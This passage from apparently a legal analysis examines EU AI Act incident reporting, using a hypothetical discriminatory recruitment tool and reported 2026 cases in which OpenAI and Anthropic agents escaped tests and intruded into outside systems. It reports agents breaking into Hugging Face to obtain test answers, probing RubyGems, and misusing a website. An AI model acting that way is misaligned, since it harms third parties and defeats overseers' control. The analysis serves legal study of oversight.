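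The Commission also says, following the Code, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes doubtful cases easier to report, since the provider does not concede that it broke the law or even that its model was at fault. But reporting gives no immunity, and the Commission could still open an investigation, for example if the root cause analysis describes a safeguard that the provider knew was weak. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages companies from sharing what they know. The AI Office has to pursue both aims, since it receives the reports and enforces the Act.

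The Code gives a practical reason to collect information before anything goes wrong. By the time a provider learns of an incident, the relevant records may be scattered, overwritten or lost. A provider that deletes its logs after a week could not complete much of the form for an incident it discovers a month later.

### A biased recruitment tool and three companies

Suppose the Lyon firm launches its CV sorter, which runs on an OpenAI model, in January 2028, when the high-risk rules for recruitment already apply. In May, the supermarket chain discovers that the tool has rejected nearly all applicants of North African origin, including well-qualified ones. EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in recruitment, so this is harm (c), and the chain has enough applicants to meet the Commission's "large scale" test.

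The **supermarket chain**, as the deployer, must inform the Lyon firm and the authorities under Article 26(5). It must also suspend its use of the tool, because it now has reason to think that the tool puts fundamental rights at risk. These duties do not remove its own liability to the applicants under discrimination law. The chain does not have to contact OpenAI, and it may not know whose model the tool uses.

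The Lyon firm must report to the French authority within 15 days, or within two days if the case is a widespread infringement. It cannot avoid this by blaming OpenAI, because its own system produced the rejections. It must then investigate and correct the fault, which may require information that only OpenAI has, such as how the model behaves when nothing but the applicant's name changes. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, requires the two companies to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the Lyon firm needs to comply with the Act. The same amending law made breaches of this rule subject to the fines in Article 99(4).

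**OpenAI** has to report to the AI Office if its model contributed to the discrimination. The mismatch between system and model doesn't matter here, since the CV sorter is plainly an AI system. The model led to the harm if it ranked identical CVs lower when they carried North African names, but not if the Lyon firm's own filter discarded applications with foreign diplomas before the model read them. A mixed case is more likely. For example, the Lyon firm might have instructed the model to prefer people who resemble the chain's current staff, and the model might have used names as a clue. OpenAI should report that case too, because indirect involvement is enough.

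As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI would have 15 days to report after learning of its model's involvement. But nothing in the Act expressly requires anyone to tell it. Under Article 73, the Lyon firm reports to the authority, and the agreement under Article 25(4) mainly covers help the model's supplier gives the tool's provider. The Code requires OpenAI to make reporting easier, but it does not oblige OpenAI's customers to report. The Lyon firm would probably contact OpenAI anyway because it needs help with the repair, and OpenAI could require such notice in its contracts. Otherwise, OpenAI might learn of the incident from the authorities, since the French authority has to notify the Commission, whose AI Office could then question OpenAI.

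This gap matters because each company holds a different part of the evidence. The chain knows whom the tool rejected, the Lyon firm has the instructions and the rankings, and OpenAI can test the model. Of the three, only OpenAI could check whether the same bias affects other recruitment tools built on its model. Wei and Heim give an aviation example of how much a second source can add. In a US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports and supplied extra information for another 7% that other people had also reported.

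The reporting thresholds can also differ. If the tool had rejected only a few applicants at a dental practice, the Lyon firm could cite the Commission's draft to argue that the infringement was too small to report. The draft does not apply to models, and the Code has no "large scale" condition for fundamental rights. OpenAI might therefore have to report an event that the Lyon firm could leave unreported, though the Code lets OpenAI keep the report short if the incident is minor.

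If the discrimination came to light today, in December 2026, OpenAI would be the only one of the three with a duty to report it under the Act, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply to recruitment tools. OpenAI would also be the least likely of the three to have noticed it.

### When one company provides both model and tool

If OpenAI sold the CV sorter itself, the report on the tool would go to the AI Office under Article 75(1a), since the EU's amending law does not list recruitment tools among the exceptions. OpenAI would also have to report the same event to the same office under Article 55(1)(c), which covers the model. The Act does not state whether one report can meet both requirements. A combined report would be sensible, provided it arrived by the earlier deadline, which could be two days for the tool if the discrimination were widespread.

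The supermarket chain would remain under national supervision, as recital 31 of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms for deployers outside the provider's group. It would therefore inform OpenAI and the French authority, while OpenAI would report to the AI Office. If OpenAI's legal representative were based in Ireland, the AI Office would pass OpenAI's account of discrimination against applicants in France to the Irish authority. The French authority might then have only the supermarket's account until the AI Office or the Irish authority shared OpenAI's.

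## The incidents of 2026 and whether they had to be reported

The first real cases to test model providers' duty to report serious incidents came in 2026, when AI agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Article 73 applies to almost nobody yet, so only Article 55(1)(c) could have required a report.

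### Four cases

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. They compromised part of the company's infrastructure, but the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. OpenAI reported the case to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

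The second case concerns RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. On 11 September, independent security researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged exploitation. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

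In the third case, OpenAI's agents used someone else's German-language website as an improvised message board. It is unclear when they did this, but the case was public by early September. The known harm is the agents' use of the site. OpenAI did not report this case either.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that one of its Claude models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during testing. It is unclear what damage the organisations suffered or whether Anthropic filed a formal serious incident report. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient, but these may not have included a formal report.

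### Whether a computer intrusion meets the definition

The agents were AI systems in operation, so the mismatch between system and model is not a problem here. Breaking into another company's computers during a test is also an "incident" on any sensible reading. It is harder to identify one of the four harms, because none of the cases involved a known death or injury.

An intrusion can be a serious incident if it irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. EU law counts some digital services as critical infrastructure, and a platform that hosts models for thousands of developers, such as Hugging Face, might conceivably qualify. But nothing public suggests that Hugging Face permanently lost essential records or equipment.

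Harm to property is a little more plausible because Article 3(49) does not require the harm to be physical. Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating the breach and securing its systems, but that expense is not obviously harm to property, and copying a file leaves the owner with the original. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that EU legislators do not ordinarily treat data as property. The harm must also be serious. An intrusion that wiped a company's only copy of its customer records would be more likely to qualify than one that only copied them.

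The strongest candidate is harm (c), the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU Charter makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, and the GDPR imposes obligations to protect it. If an agent opened files with the names, messages or passwords of people in the EU, someone may have infringed the GDPR, but it is not obvious who:

- **The organisation that the agent broke into** must keep personal data secure. But in a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequate security.
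- **The company that ran the agent** needs a legal basis for any personal data it processes. It could reply that it never decided to collect the data, since the GDPR's main obligations fall on whoever determines the purpose and means of the processing. That reply is weaker if the company knowingly kept the data afterwards, for example in the agent's logs, because storage is also processing.

EU law also requires member states to make hacking a crime, but this rule is less useful for establishing harm (c) because it concerns intentional access and places the obligation on governments. A company whose agent hacks someone by accident has probably not infringed it.

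Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis argues that OpenAI may not have been required to file the report it did. Whether the case was reportable probably depends on what the agents accessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the incident affected customers in the EU. If it exposed their personal data, there is a reasonable argument that it caused harm (c), which does not require a large-scale infringement. If the agents took only test answers and technical files, it is hard to see which harm occurred.

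The second half of Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion is easier to accept. Suppose the same agents had escaped from the same test and broken into a server that held only the answers. OpenAI would have lost control of its agents in the same way, and the authorities could learn just as much from it. But it would probably not count as a serious incident, because the server held no personal data. The duty to report therefore depends on what an intruder happens to find, and the last words of the article's full title, "If We're Lucky", are a fair description of it.

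The case for reporting the RubyGems incident is weaker, because a failed attempt to exploit a flaw is a near miss, which the definition excludes. The researchers' account might still be right, since OpenAI said only that it could not confirm it. But a provider's duty to act on a reasonable suspicion concerns the link between its model and a harm, and here there may have been no harm. If someone later showed that the agents had altered software in the registry, the incident could become reportable, because other programs might have downloaded the altered version.

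The case also shows how much prompt reporting depends on a provider's own monitoring. Four months passed between the agents' activity in May and the researchers' disclosure. The Code's deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that overlooks one can report it months later and still be on time, though it might have failed in its separate duty to keep track of incidents.

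The German-language website probably falls below the threshold too. The messages were a nuisance, but if the owner could delete them and restore the pages, the harm to property was neither serious nor permanent. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about "the wiki", which appears to be this website.

Anthropic would need to know what its model had opened or copied in each organisation before it could rule out a serious incident. A single intrusion into a hospital's patient records might meet the definition. The number of organisations does not settle the question, because three intrusions that exposed no personal data and damaged nothing would be no closer to meeting the definition than one.

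Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since it reported only what seems to be its most serious case. That may be true, but the narrowness comes mostly from the Act itself. On the public facts, a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion as a precaution and not to report the other two cases. That advice is harder to defend under the Code, because its separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches could include the intrusion even if it caused none of the four harms.

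American law has a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena found that the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Those laws share four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to prove before an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the theft of a model or the loss of control over one should be reportable even if no harm follows. Under that rule, whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported would not depend on what was on a server.

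### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Even if an intrusion meets the definition, the Act may not apply to the model that caused it. Both the Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents happened during tests, and two provisions exclude much of what companies do before releasing a model.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any "research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Such a model is itself outside the category that Article 55 regulates, so its developer has no duty to report what the model does.

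Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In the comments that Bot Mutiny reproduces, he added that treating an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service would be "a bit of a stretch". The Act's wording supports him, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

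This argument is much stronger for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both exclusions end when a model reaches the market, so they do not cover later tests of the same model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in the EU when the test took place, OpenAI had the full duties of Article 55 for it. For the test, OpenAI had switched off safety filters that block dangerous cyber activity for ordinary users. Such filters are usually separate from the model, and removing them does not turn a released model into an unreleased one, though OpenAI could argue that it was testing a different version.

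The released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, must also have contributed to the harm. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If the unreleased model carried out the whole intrusion while GPT-5.6 Sol worked on a different part of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol led to no harm, and OpenAI would have to report the incident only if the Act covered the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol found the way into a server and the unreleased model then used it, GPT-5.6 Sol's indirect involvement would be enough. OpenAI's logs could presumably show which scenario is closer to what happened.

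#### Internal use

Andrš argues that a model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally, including to develop new AI, and such use can go well beyond testing.

The best support for this view is recital 97. It exempts a company's own model from the model obligations if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. This implies that other internal uses can bring a model within the Act. For example, if OpenAI used its research model to write essential code for ChatGPT, the exemption would not apply. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

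One objection is that a recital cannot override an article, and the articles refer to placing a model on the market, which ordinarily means supplying it to someone else. Another is that Recital 97 also repeats that the definition does not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. But a model that a company also uses to run its business is no longer used solely for those purposes, so an accident during a later test might be covered. Whether the July test was covered would then depend less on its purpose than on what else OpenAI was doing with the model at the time.

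The Commission could also argue that the unreleased model was on the market. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, so this argument could apply if the unreleased model was a further-trained version of one that OpenAI already sold in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and the argument fails if OpenAI trained the new model from scratch.

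#### Escape from a test

A Commission official, however, told Euronews on condition of anonymity that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason to regulate such escapes, but it does not identify a provision that already does so. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and the article does not mention effects on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an agent that attacks a stranger's server during a laboratory test.

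Recital 115 somewhat supports the official, because it mentions a model's development as well as its use, and most development happens before release. If Article 2(8) excluded every accident before release, the reference to development would have little effect, but it would still cover models that companies continue to develop once they are on the market. A court could therefore give effect to both provisions without extending the Act to unreleased models.

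The exclusion matters because the authorities often know least about the models that companies keep to themselves. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to be more capable than released ones in most cases, and companies may run them with fewer safeguards. If Scannell is right, a company could lose control of such a model and have no duty under Article 55 to tell the AI Office, even if someone died.

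### What the Commission has done

Senior Commission officials responded on 31 July by calling on AI developers to have tools for monitoring their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and in early September the Commission warned the industry to take incident reporting seriously.

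Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin notes that she did not name the companies in her Dublin speech on 14 October, but dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already identified OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October.

The Commission sent a second request in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked for information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At a press briefing on 25 November, the Commission's spokesperson confirmed that both companies had answered both requests, but he refused to say how many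 incidents there had been (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January. The Commission was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

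These steps show little about how the Commission interprets "serious incident". The Commission can send a request to any provider of a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic are such providers because of the models they already sell, so a request does not imply that the Act covers their unreleased models. The spokesperson's statement about RubyGems was not a finding against OpenAI either. Failing to report breaks the law only if a serious incident occurred, and the Commission has not publicly said that one did.

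The November questions are more informative. The Commission asked for the number of incidents, which showed that it did not consider its existing information complete. It also asked where they affected the EU, which fits the anonymous official's theory, although Article 55(1)(c) does not expressly require the harm to occur in the EU. But most of the questions concern risk assessment and security, which are separate duties from incident reporting under Article 55.

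Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the research exemption. The risk-assessment duty in Article 55(1)(b) extends to a model's development, so the Commission could fine OpenAI or Anthropic under it without proving any of the four harms or settling whether a computer intrusion is a serious incident. It would still have to show that the Act covered the models involved. At least three of the four incidents also began before the Commission gained its power to impose fines on 2 August, so the companies could challenge a fine for what happened earlier. Timing would be less of a problem under Article 55(1)(c), since a failure to report arguably continues until the provider files the report, but the Commission would then have to prove that a serious incident had occurred.
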